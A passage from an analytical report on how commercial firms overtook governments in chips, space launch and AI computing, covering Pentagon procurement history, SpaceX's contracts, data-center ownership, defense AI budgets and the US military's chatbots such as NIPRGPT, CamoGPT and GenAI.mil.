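Getting the chips into weapons proved harder than making them. Slomovic found that by 1988 only one system, the F-111D bomber, was receiving VHSIC circuit cards. Contractors blamed program managers, who did not want to risk their budgets on an expensive and untried part. The Pentagon also restricted commercial use of the technology to keep it from the Soviet Union. The contractors had invested about $300 million of their own and wanted to sell to the larger civilian market. Without those sales, they could not make enough chips to lower prices. Intel used money from civilian sales to pay for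 its 80486 processor, which it released in 1989 with more than a million transistors.

Some assessments of VHSIC were more favorable. Fong (1986), in *The potential for industrial policy*, praised its managers for drawing on private advice and making companies compete. The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) reported that the new technology was steadily reaching both weapons and commercial industry, though the office was assessing its own work. Many of the chips performed as designed, but the program was supposed to give the military a lead, and at best it kept a few suppliers near the frontier that other companies were setting.

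### The order to buy commercial

William Perry was the Pentagon's head of research from 1977 to 1981, and VHSIC began during his tenure. In the early 1980s he chaired a Defense Science Board task force that recommended the program as a model for other technologies. As defense secretary in 1994, he took nearly the opposite approach and told the armed forces to buy what industry already made.

The Pentagon then had about 31,000 military specifications and standards, which prescribed in detail how contractors had to make and test everything from jet engines to shotgun shells. Perry's Department of Defense memo of June 29, 1994, *Specifications & Standards*, reversed the order of preference. Buyers were first to describe the performance they wanted and let the supplier decide how to achieve it. If that was impractical, they were to use an industry standard. They could use a military specification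 only as a last resort, and only with a waiver.

The White House strategy gave the reasons. The Pentagon was paying $10 for chips almost identical to ones that sold commercially for $1. Electronics companies brought out new products every three or four years, while a defense system usually took ten years or more. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had replaced a $34,000 military satellite-navigation receiver with a $1,300 commercial one. The Air Force had urgently ordered 6,000 commercial radios from Motorola and waived its technical rules, but procurement law still required proof that the government was getting the lowest price. Motorola did not keep the records to prove it, and a mistake could have been a felony. The Japanese government eventually bought the radios and donated them.

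In *Defense Must Open the Commercial Door*, Perry (1998) wrote that the commercial electronics industry had relied on the Defense Department through the 1970s, but that the department now had to rely on industry.

Sources disagree about how much the reform achieved. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) warned that the Pentagon had been trying to reduce its reliance on military specifications for more than 20 years with only modest success. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported expected savings of close to $1 billion a year. Toh and Mullins argue that the broader turn to private suppliers failed to cut costs, because defense companies merged as budgets fell, reducing competition. The Pentagon's 2022 review of competition counted 51 leading aerospace and defense contractors in the 1990s and five by 2022. Perry's order could still have saved money, since it mainly affected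 parts, while the mergers left fewer companies able to build a whole aircraft or missile.

Complete weapons are still slow to arrive. Legis1, a legislative news site, summarizes a GAO finding that major programs now take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable version. The state withdrew further from making chips. GAO's *Defense Microelectronics* reported in 2005 that a Pentagon-funded plant that had made circuits for Trident nuclear missiles had closed. A second plant, which made classified circuits, was due to close in 2006 because the next generation of chips would cost too much to produce, and the Pentagon planned to buy those circuits from a commercial supplier too.

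### How NASA bought a cheaper rocket

NASA traditionally bought rockets on cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. Taxpayers covered any overrun, and the government usually owned the hardware. In 2006, with the Space Shuttle due to retire, NASA offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones in developing vehicles to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It let them keep the rockets but expected them to invest their own money. Once the vehicles worked, NASA would pay for deliveries.

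The payments depended on results. When Rocketplane Kistler, one of the first two companies NASA chose, could not raise enough private money, NASA ended its agreement in 2007 and brought in Orbital Sciences instead. The other was SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002. Zapata, in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, calculated that by 2011 NASA had paid SpaceX $396 million for development and the company had added $454 million. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012.

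A cost comparison then made the program famous. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) estimated the cost of developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by entering its weight and technical details into a cost model that NASA shared with the Air Force. The estimate was $3.98 billion under NASA's traditional approach and $1.70 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX had actually spent about $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1, and NASA verified both figures.

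The tenfold gap shrank when the analysts corrected their data. After visiting SpaceX, they learned that Falcon 9 reused more of Falcon 1, and more off-the-shelf parts, than they had assumed. Their new estimate was $1.38 billion for a cost-plus contract and $443 million for a fixed-price one. About half of the remaining difference arose because they left the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for contingencies out of the fixed-price estimate. Their model inputs also assumed that the fixed-price team would be leaner and more efficient, so the lower cost was partly an assumption. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the contract itself saved.

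Even so, $390 million was remarkably low, which SpaceX credited to a small workforce, few layers of management and doing most work in-house. It estimated that a dollar of work sent outside would cost $3 to $5 after subcontractors added overhead and profit. Zapata also found that NASA paid about $89,000 for each kilogram SpaceX delivered to the station, compared with $135,000 for Orbital and $272,000 for the Shuttle, in 2017 dollars and counting failed flights as delivering nothing.

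NASA's money came when American companies had few other launch customers. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported in 2011 that weak demand and foreign competition had hurt the US market for medium-sized rockets. By 2014 SpaceX had contracts for nearly 50 missions worth about $5 billion, according to a company statement on SpaceRef, and its customers included commercial satellite operators. It used the revenue to make the rocket reusable, first landing a booster in December 2015 and flying one again in March 2017.

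### How the United States came to depend on SpaceX

From 2006, United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, launched nearly all large national-security satellites. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete for these launches, and the Air Force approved Falcon 9 for them the following year.

SpaceX's rivals then ran into trouble. United Launch Alliance's Atlas V used Russian engines, which Congress restricted after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its replacement first flew in January 2024. Orbital's Antares rocket used Russian engines and a Ukrainian first stage, and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine cut off both. The Cygnus cargo ship, which Antares had carried, moved to Falcon 9. In 2014, Boeing won a $4.2 billion contract to carry astronauts, and SpaceX won one for $2.6 billion. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures on its first crewed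 flight in June 2024, and its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX Dragon nine months later.

In 2024 SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets 134 times and United Launch Alliance flew five missions. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, counts 55 commercial cargo missions to the International Space Station and more than 75 people who have flown to space on commercial rockets, nearly all of them in SpaceX's Dragon capsule. The Space Force has tried to preserve some competition. In April 2025 it gave SpaceX 28 of 54 planned national-security missions and split the others between United Launch Alliance and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin.

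### The threats of June 2025

On June 5, 2025, Donald Trump and Elon Musk fell out in public over the president's budget bill. Trump wrote on his social network that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. At the time, no other American spacecraft could carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA's only alternative was to buy more seats on Russian capsules. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, urged him to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. Musk withdrew the threat that evening after a stranger on X advised him to cool off.

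Trump did not carry out his threat either. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. The *Washington Post* had reported in June that officials at both agencies were urging SpaceX's competitors to speed up their own rockets and capsules.

Musk had more leverage in the short run, because the government could not replace Dragon within months and SpaceX did not need NASA's money to survive. Two days before the quarrel, he had said he expected SpaceX's revenue that year to be about $15.5 billion, with about $1.1 billion from NASA. That would make NASA's share roughly 7%, the same as the military's share of semiconductor sales in the mid-1980s, though the $1.1 billion leaves out Pentagon contracts. But SpaceX launches from government sites in Florida and California and needs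 federal licenses to fly, so withdrawing Dragon, the only American spacecraft that could bring astronauts home, would have put the company at risk.

Neither man followed through. An army's leverage over a supplier depends heavily on how soon it can find a substitute, and the Pentagon had none for Dragon. It could cut off Anthropic in 2026 partly because other companies offered comparable models, although it found replacing Claude slow.

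### Why civilian revenue matters, and where states still led

The mechanism is clearest in the chip industry. As civilian sales grow, companies make more chips, and each one gets cheaper. They reinvest the income, assign their best engineers to the larger market and release a new generation every few years. A defense ministry has to define a requirement, win a budget, hold a competition and test the result, and by then the commercial product has usually changed again. The ministry can still pay for a special version, but it spreads the cost over far fewer units. Secrecy makes this worse by keeping the special version out of the civilian market.

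A military can stay close to the frontier for years after it stops being the main customer, as long as its needs resemble those of commercial buyers. The government's share of integrated circuit sales fell below half in 1967, but the Pentagon did not start its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program until 1979.

Space launch fits the mechanism less well. SpaceX built Falcon 9 cheaply while NASA was still its most important customer, so commercial revenue cannot explain the rocket's low initial cost. NASA's way of buying the rocket and the company's habit of making its own parts probably mattered more at first. Commercial revenue became decisive later, when it paid for reuse and for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, whose satellites made up about two-thirds of the cargo flights in 2024. For AI, this means a government could get more for its money by changing how it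 buys, but frontier labs already have the large commercial revenue that SpaceX had to build up.

Companies did not overtake the state in every technology. The White House acknowledged in its strategy that munitions and nuclear attack submarines have no commercial counterpart, and it expected military superiority to come from combining commercial parts with defense contractors' skill in designing and integrating whole weapons. Perry's memo let the Navy's director of nuclear propulsion keep setting his own specifications.

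Stealth aircraft are the clearest example. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force translated it, and in the 1970s Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, used it in a computer program that predicted how strongly an aircraft made of flat panels would reflect radar. The Pentagon's research agency paid for two test aircraft, and Perry, as research chief, pushed the program forward. The resulting F-117 entered service in secret in 1983. China's first stealth fighter entered service 34 years later, in 2017. Airlines have no use for stealth, so no civilian market gave companies a reason to invest in it.

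The F-117 also shows that a lead in weapons does not require a lead in components. Lockheed's designers used flat panels because they could not yet calculate how curved surfaces reflect radar. Faster computers later helped their rival Northrop design the curved B-2 bomber. An army could similarly build the best targeting or code-breaking system on a model it bought from a company.

### The trouble with choosing known outcomes

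Historians pick cases like these after the outcome is known, which makes the explanations look stronger than they are. Someone choosing examples in 1965 would have grouped microchips with the atomic bomb, as a technology that the government had brought into existence and was the main buyer of. Growing civilian demand looks like the obvious reason companies overtook the state only because we now know that it grew.

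NASA used similar fixed-price terms with SpaceX and with companies that did much worse. Kistler never flew a rocket, and by early 2025 Boeing had lost more than $2 billion on Starliner. SpaceX's success depended heavily on the company itself, so studying SpaceX alone would overstate the contract's effect.

Commercial markets can also fail to appear. In 1998 an observer could have cited Iridium, a satellite telephone company backed by Motorola, as another case of companies overtaking the state. Iridium spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in August 1999, nine months after opening for business, because too few civilians wanted its phones. Its satellites stayed in orbit because the Pentagon signed a $72 million contract in December 2000 and became its most important customer.

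## Money, computing power and people

The US government owned the world's most powerful AI computer as recently as 2019. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the most powerful was Colossus, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, had filled with 200,000 newer chips for about $7 billion. The government could afford to retake the lead, but it would have to divert money from weapons and hire researchers who earn far more in industry and often are not US citizens.

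### Who owns the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks how the lead in computing power shifted, using a public dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The data came from company announcements, the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models. The dataset includes only systems that used chips suited to AI and had at least 1% of the computing power of the strongest system at the time they started running.

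Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed owners. Governments kept building, but their leading machines grew 1.9-fold a year while those of companies grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to about 47-fold and 390-fold.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, with about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Since governments usually publicize their scientific computers, Pilz and colleagues think the true shift toward companies may be larger. However, the dataset is built from public sources and cannot include secret government machines, and leaving those out would overstate the shift.

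Newer counts, which use different methods, also show that companies own most AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure covers only five companies, so it is not directly comparable with the older dataset's 80% for all companies.

The owner of a data center is often not its user. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but OpenAI uses it. Anthropic began using Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site, in June 2026. A government could rent capacity in the same way, so it could use more computing power than it owns.

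### The largest machines in one unit

Analysts compare AI machines in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. The table compares the largest company sites, from Epoch AI's current data, with the US government's four largest known AI machines, which all belong to Energy Department laboratories.

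| System | Main user | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 100% | Running |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 69% | Running |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 55% | Running |
| Solstice | Energy Department | About 250,000 | 17% | Announced |
| Lux | Energy Department | 50,000–130,000 | 3–9% | Running |
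| El Capitan | Energy Department | About 44,000 | 3% | Running |
| Equinox | Energy Department | About 25,000 | 2% | Due in 2026 |

The government rows are rough conversions to H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan, the nuclear weapons computer at Lawrence Livermore, at 22% of the original Colossus, or about 44,000 H100s. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* lists 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox. The conversion rate for these chips comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which counts 110,000 Blackwell chips as 278,000 H100-equivalents.

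Of the four government machines, Lux has the least certain capacity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Oak Ridge's director said it would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan. The estimate depends on whether he meant El Capitan's theoretical peak or its lower benchmark score. Even with the higher figure, the four together would have less than half the capacity of Abilene.

The site power estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size would not change the comparison with El Capitan, because Colossus 2 exceeds it more than thirtyfold.

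In the better-known TOP500 ranking, by contrast, a Chinese government-run center has the fastest machine and American government laboratories hold the next three places, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But the ranking uses a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters for simulating nuclear explosions or the weather, whereas AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. Entry is also voluntary, and companies rarely enter their AI data centers. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centers taking up new hardware.

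Government projects also move more slowly. In October 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced that a new partnership with industry would build Lux at record speed and have it ready in early 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was running by November 2026. In roughly those thirteen months, Colossus 2 grew by about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, at least nine times Lux's whole capacity.

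Oak Ridge's next government supercomputer, Discovery, is due in 2028, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. The NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, plans two more at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026). But the computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana may reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Solstice would have about 7% of that computing power.

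### Corporate and defense spending

In early 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year. Alphabet, Google's parent, forecast $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, for a total of roughly $500 billion across the three. Some of this pays for things other than computing, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure and covers the whole country. It puts US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks at 1.4% of economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share and equal to more than $400 billion a year.

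The labs are much smaller than the cloud companies that supply them, but they are growing quickly. OpenAI said in January that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February. Both figures have risen steeply since. Revenue from customers pays for the next model, as civilian sales paid for Intel's processors while the Pentagon's chip program stalled.

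The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request gave autonomous systems their own budget line for the first time, at $13.4 billion. Most of that was for drones, and only a small part was for AI software. The three companies' planned investment was nearly forty times the entire budget line.

The fiscal 2027 request is much bigger. It includes $54.6 billion for an autonomous warfare office that had $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole request is $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current budget. However, $350 billion of it would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of the office's money depends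 on that route. If Congress approves it, the money will mainly buy drones and the systems that control them. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, is closer to frontier AI, but Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts it at $5 billion.

### What one cluster would cost the Pentagon

OpenAI uses the Stargate Abilene data center. As of November 1, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts its capital cost at $31.2 billion and the power capacity of its computers at 824 megawatts.

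Spreading the capital cost over five years, a common accounting life for AI chips, gives $6.2 billion a year. Cooling and other equipment raise the site's capacity to about 1,070 megawatts. If it draws 70% of that on average and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, power adds about $0.5 billion a year. Matching the cluster for one year would cost about $6.8 billion, before staff.

A program may need more than one cluster-year to produce a model, because labs also use computing for experiments and other research. If a final training run occupies the whole site for three months, it uses a quarter of a cluster-year. Dividing that quarter by Denain and Wu's estimates of the share of a lab's computing that goes to final runs gives 2.6 cluster-years for a program that works like OpenAI and 1.1 for one that follows the frontier like MiniMax.

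The Pentagon asked for about $142 billion in regular funds for research, development and testing in fiscal 2026. The table compares the costs with that figure.

| What the Pentagon would pay for | Cost | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene's computing power for one year | $6.8 billion | 5% |
| All computing for one model, following the frontier | $7.5 billion | 5% |
| All computing for one model, leading the frontier | $17.6 billion | 12% |
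| The same two programs with research staff | $11–25 billion | 7–17% |
| Buying a site like Abilene outright | $31.2 billion | 22% |

The staff row is an estimate based on researchers accounting for 29% of the total, the lowest share in the 2024 cost study of frontier models. That study covered much cheaper models, so the estimate may be too high.

The military could afford these amounts, since the 2027 request for the drone office alone would cover a site like Abilene with $23 billion left over. But most of the research budget goes to developing and testing particular weapons, and only about $20 billion goes to basic science and early technology. A program funded from that $20 billion would use at least half of it.

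The yearly cost also assumes that the Pentagon could rent the machines or would use the site for five years. To own enough machines to lead, it would have to pay about $81 billion up front for 2.6 sites. It would also have to keep raising its spending. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have since 2020, the $25 billion program would exceed the whole research budget in about a year and a half. Companies cannot sustain that growth for long either. Epoch AI estimated in June that, by the third quarter of 2026, the five biggest cloud companies were on course to invest more cash than their businesses generated, so they increasingly need to borrow.

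A slump in AI investment could help the military. Half-used data centers might need a large government customer to keep running, as Iridium's satellites did, and the Pentagon could bargain for cheap access.

### Researchers

Frontier labs pay far more than the government. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The highest salary on the main federal pay scale is just under $200,000.

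The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy tried to narrow the gap. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes an order to use special authorities across the department that allow faster hiring and salaries above the normal scale. Each part of the Pentagon was to submit an AI hiring plan within 60 days. However, a memo cannot raise the pay limits that Congress has set. The department also planned to borrow engineers from Tech Force, a government program that offers technologists two-year posts at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. These posts may attract people who want to serve for a while, but they will not give the department a frontier research team.

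In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief and a former OpenAI research chief, as lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They can advise on what to buy while keeping their main careers in industry.

The Pentagon could afford to compete for AI researchers. Paying a thousand of them $1.5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 1% of its research budget. Federal pay rules prevent it from paying its own employees that much, but contractors can. Contractors employed most of the Manhattan Project's staff. A state-led AI project would probably rely on them too, which would leave it dependent on the companies it was trying to overtake.

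Citizenship rules are harder to work around. Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and the average top-secret investigation took about eight months in 2025. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become US citizens, but a classified project that excluded non-citizens would still lose a large part of the field.

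Wartime governments have relaxed security rules. Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen, was leading the Chicago reactor work while Italy was at war with the United States. In 1943 General Groves overrode his own security officers to clear Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos. But most of the foreign scientists who worked on the bomb came from allied countries or had fled Germany and its allies. Many of today's AI researchers have family in China, the country that American officials most want to keep out.

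### If a crisis freed the money

Peacetime budgets are a poor guide to what a frightened government would spend. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, US defense spending rose from about 5% of economic output to about 14% in 1953. An increase of nine percentage points of output today would be more than six times what the country invests in computing infrastructure. At that level of spending, the limits would be chip factories, power lines and skilled people rather than money.

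A state could also seize existing computing power. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, which makes the chips easier to commandeer than if thousands of companies owned them. Under emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, the US government could also have its orders for new chips filled first. Seizure would save time more than money, because the Constitution requires fair payment for seized property, and the Abilene data center would still cost around $31 billion.

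Speed is a strong argument for this route. xAI began clearing land for its Colossus 2 data center in February 2025 and had the first 110,000 chips running by October. A government with emergency powers might build as quickly, but it would probably need the same builders and suppliers. Taking over a finished site would be even quicker.

If the government seized a lab's largest cluster, the lab would lose the customer fees and confidence that keep investors interested, which would damage the business that funds the next generation of models. The government would also depend on the lab's staff. It can order a company to perform a contract, but it would have great difficulty forcing researchers to come up with good ideas, and those with foreign passports could leave. A seized cluster would therefore be most useful if its operators agreed with the reason for the seizure.

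Some governments are already spending more without an emergency. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that governments backed more new AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. That count doesn't reflect the projects' size, and many could be far smaller than Abilene.

### What the counts leave out

Analysts could easily overlook a classified cluster of moderate size. Epoch AI's map of data centers covered 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, and much of the rest is probably in smaller sites that are hard to identify. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, larger than El Capitan, would use under 1% of the chips delivered by late 2025. One the size of the Abilene data center would use about 7% of them and cost nearly a third of the annual US intelligence budget, which is a little over $100 billion and also pays for satellites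 and salaries.

Better methods also reduce the computing power that a late starter needs. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount required to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the requirement to an eighth, and a machine the size of Solstice could then train a model that would need about 2 million H100-equivalents today. The government would first have to obtain the new methods through publications, hiring or contracts. Its model would still be two years behind, since the leading labs would use the same methods on larger machines.

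Copying a stronger model through distillation is cheaper still, because developers train on its answers and need neither its weights nor most of the experiments behind it. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting a small Meta model with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and the adapted model's answers looked similar to those of the OpenAI model. Berkeley researchers soon found that such copies picked up the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge. Larger efforts can transfer more, but they still depend on a model that someone else paid to build, and suppliers' terms often forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor.

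A copy or an open-weight model also needs chips to run. The Pentagon wants to give about 3 million military and civilian staff access to frontier models, and its January strategy ordered a large expansion of computing capacity, from data centers to units in the field. Even if it never trains a frontier model, it will compete with the labs for hardware.

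## What the US military and government run today

About 700,000 people used NIPRGPT, the most widely used chatbot that a US military service has built for itself. The Air Force shut it down on December 31, 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon opened a portal to Google's Gemini. Every large language model the armed forces have acknowledged using started as a company's model. The government has supplied computers, security approvals and sometimes military documents for extra training.

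Officials and reporters use "building" an AI to describe four kinds of work with very different costs. Hosting means running a finished model on government computers. Retrieval adds software that finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. Training a new model from scratch costs billions of dollars at the frontier. The US military hosts models and sets up retrieval itself and hires companies for fine-tuning, but it has never announced a frontier training run.

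### The services' own chatbots

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT in June 2024 and named it after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. ChatGPT had become popular, and leaders wanted an approved tool so that troops would not paste sensitive information into public websites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Users logged in with their military ID cards and asked for help with letters, background papers and code. More than 80,000 people tried it in the first three months.

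At NIPRGPT's launch, the laboratory ran open-source models on its own machines and did no training, according to a report carried by Nordot. NIPRGPT later included customized commercial models, reportedly among them Gemini and Claude, but the Air Force never published a list. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirmed that the system used retrieval and met Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud-security level for unclassified data. Officials treated its architecture as restricted information.

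The Army's equivalent, CamoGPT, had 75,000 users by August 2025. Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, describes a team of three active-duty service members and five contractors at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, said they hosted models from companies like Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training their own. An earlier WIRED article, excerpted in Readwise's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*, reported that CamoGPT ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 and that its managers considered the model "expendable" if a better one appeared. Unlike NIPRGPT, CamoGPT also worked on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information.

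Commercial products displaced both chatbots within about two years. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. It also set up a workspace through Ask Sage, a company that connects government users to many models, under a contract worth up to $49 million over five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. By January 2026 the workspace offered more than 23 industry models, and the Army had turned CamoGPT back into a research tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026). Some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting money by duplicating their products.

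The Air Force had planned to keep NIPRGPT running into 2026. When the Pentagon's portal opened, the Air Force gave users three weeks to move and no tool for exporting their work, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The speed makes sense because the services had built an approved place to run other people's models. Once companies obtained the same approvals, a team of eight had little left to offer on unclassified networks.

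Doyle still wanted an Army model, because one trained on Army doctrine and acronyms would answer soldiers' questions better. In August 2026 the Army's AI center and a start-up, EdgeRunner AI, announced one. They fine-tuned an open-weight model on Army data, some of it from CamoGPT, and designed it to run on machines with no outside connection. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports the company's figure that errors fell by up to 37% on six Army tests, which the partners wrote themselves.

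EdgeRunner reported in 2025 that a small model, fine-tuned from one of OpenAI's open-weight models, matched GPT-5 on most of the company's own military tests. A company that writes both the model and the test has an advantage. Still, a small model with the right documents could plausibly match a frontier model on questions about Army medicine or equipment, which need specialized knowledge more than broad reasoning.

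### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as the only model. Fortune (2026) reported that staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and that at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether it was a hacking attempt. By early February, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. A plan to add Claude fell through in the dispute over usage restrictions.

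GenAI.mil grew quickly, but officials' usage figures conflict. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million users after two months. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal at least once and about 500,000 were using generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, a top official said that more than 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

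If Mazol was right about daily use, Michael's figure was about three times too high. The weekly figure is also larger than Mazol's all-time total, so the two officials probably counted different things, such as visits and people. The starting point of 80,000 is doubtful too. NIPRGPT alone reached roughly that many users in its first three months, in 2024, and had 700,000 before it closed. The safest reading is that more than half of the Pentagon's 3 million people have tried GenAI.mil and about a sixth use AI regularly. That would be a large expansion, but smaller than officials describe.

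Heavier use also costs more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference where Mazol spoke that the department lacked the computing capacity for AI in every product. He wanted to match model size to the task. If he succeeds, many staff will use models below the frontier because they are cheaper, even after the Pentagon approves better ones.

Classified work runs on other systems. The best known is the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. Harper reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it. The government has been involved with Maven longer and more closely than with any chatbot. The program began in 2017, when the Pentagon hired companies to train software to recognize objects in drone video. Its language models are commercial.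 Maven used Claude until the Pentagon switched to models from OpenAI and xAI in 2026.

### The reports of a Pentagon model

In March 2026 several news reports gave the impression that the Pentagon was building its own large language models. The story began with Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), which described the department as working to develop alternatives to Anthropic's tools. The official was Stanley, who said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments" and that engineering work on them had begun, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*.

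"Government-owned" describes the environments, not the large language models inside them. The engineering he mentioned was most likely installing models, connecting them to military software and passing security tests. Other details in the coverage support this. Stanley expected to start switching in a little over a month, far too soon to train a competitive model from scratch, and the candidates were OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. In *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*, heise online expected the government to get OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. By September, Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok.

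The Army's Victor produced similar confusion. Victor combines an online forum, where soldiers share lessons from the field, with a chatbot that answers questions and cites the posts it drew on. IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops* presented it as the Army's move to build and control its AI entirely in-house. But the article also quotes the Army's technology chief, Alex Miller, as saying that an outside company, which he would not name, runs and fine-tunes the models. It describes Victor as trained on data from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but a chatbot that cites its sources relies mainly on retrieval. Victor was not the Army's first chatbot either, since CamoGPT was about two years older.

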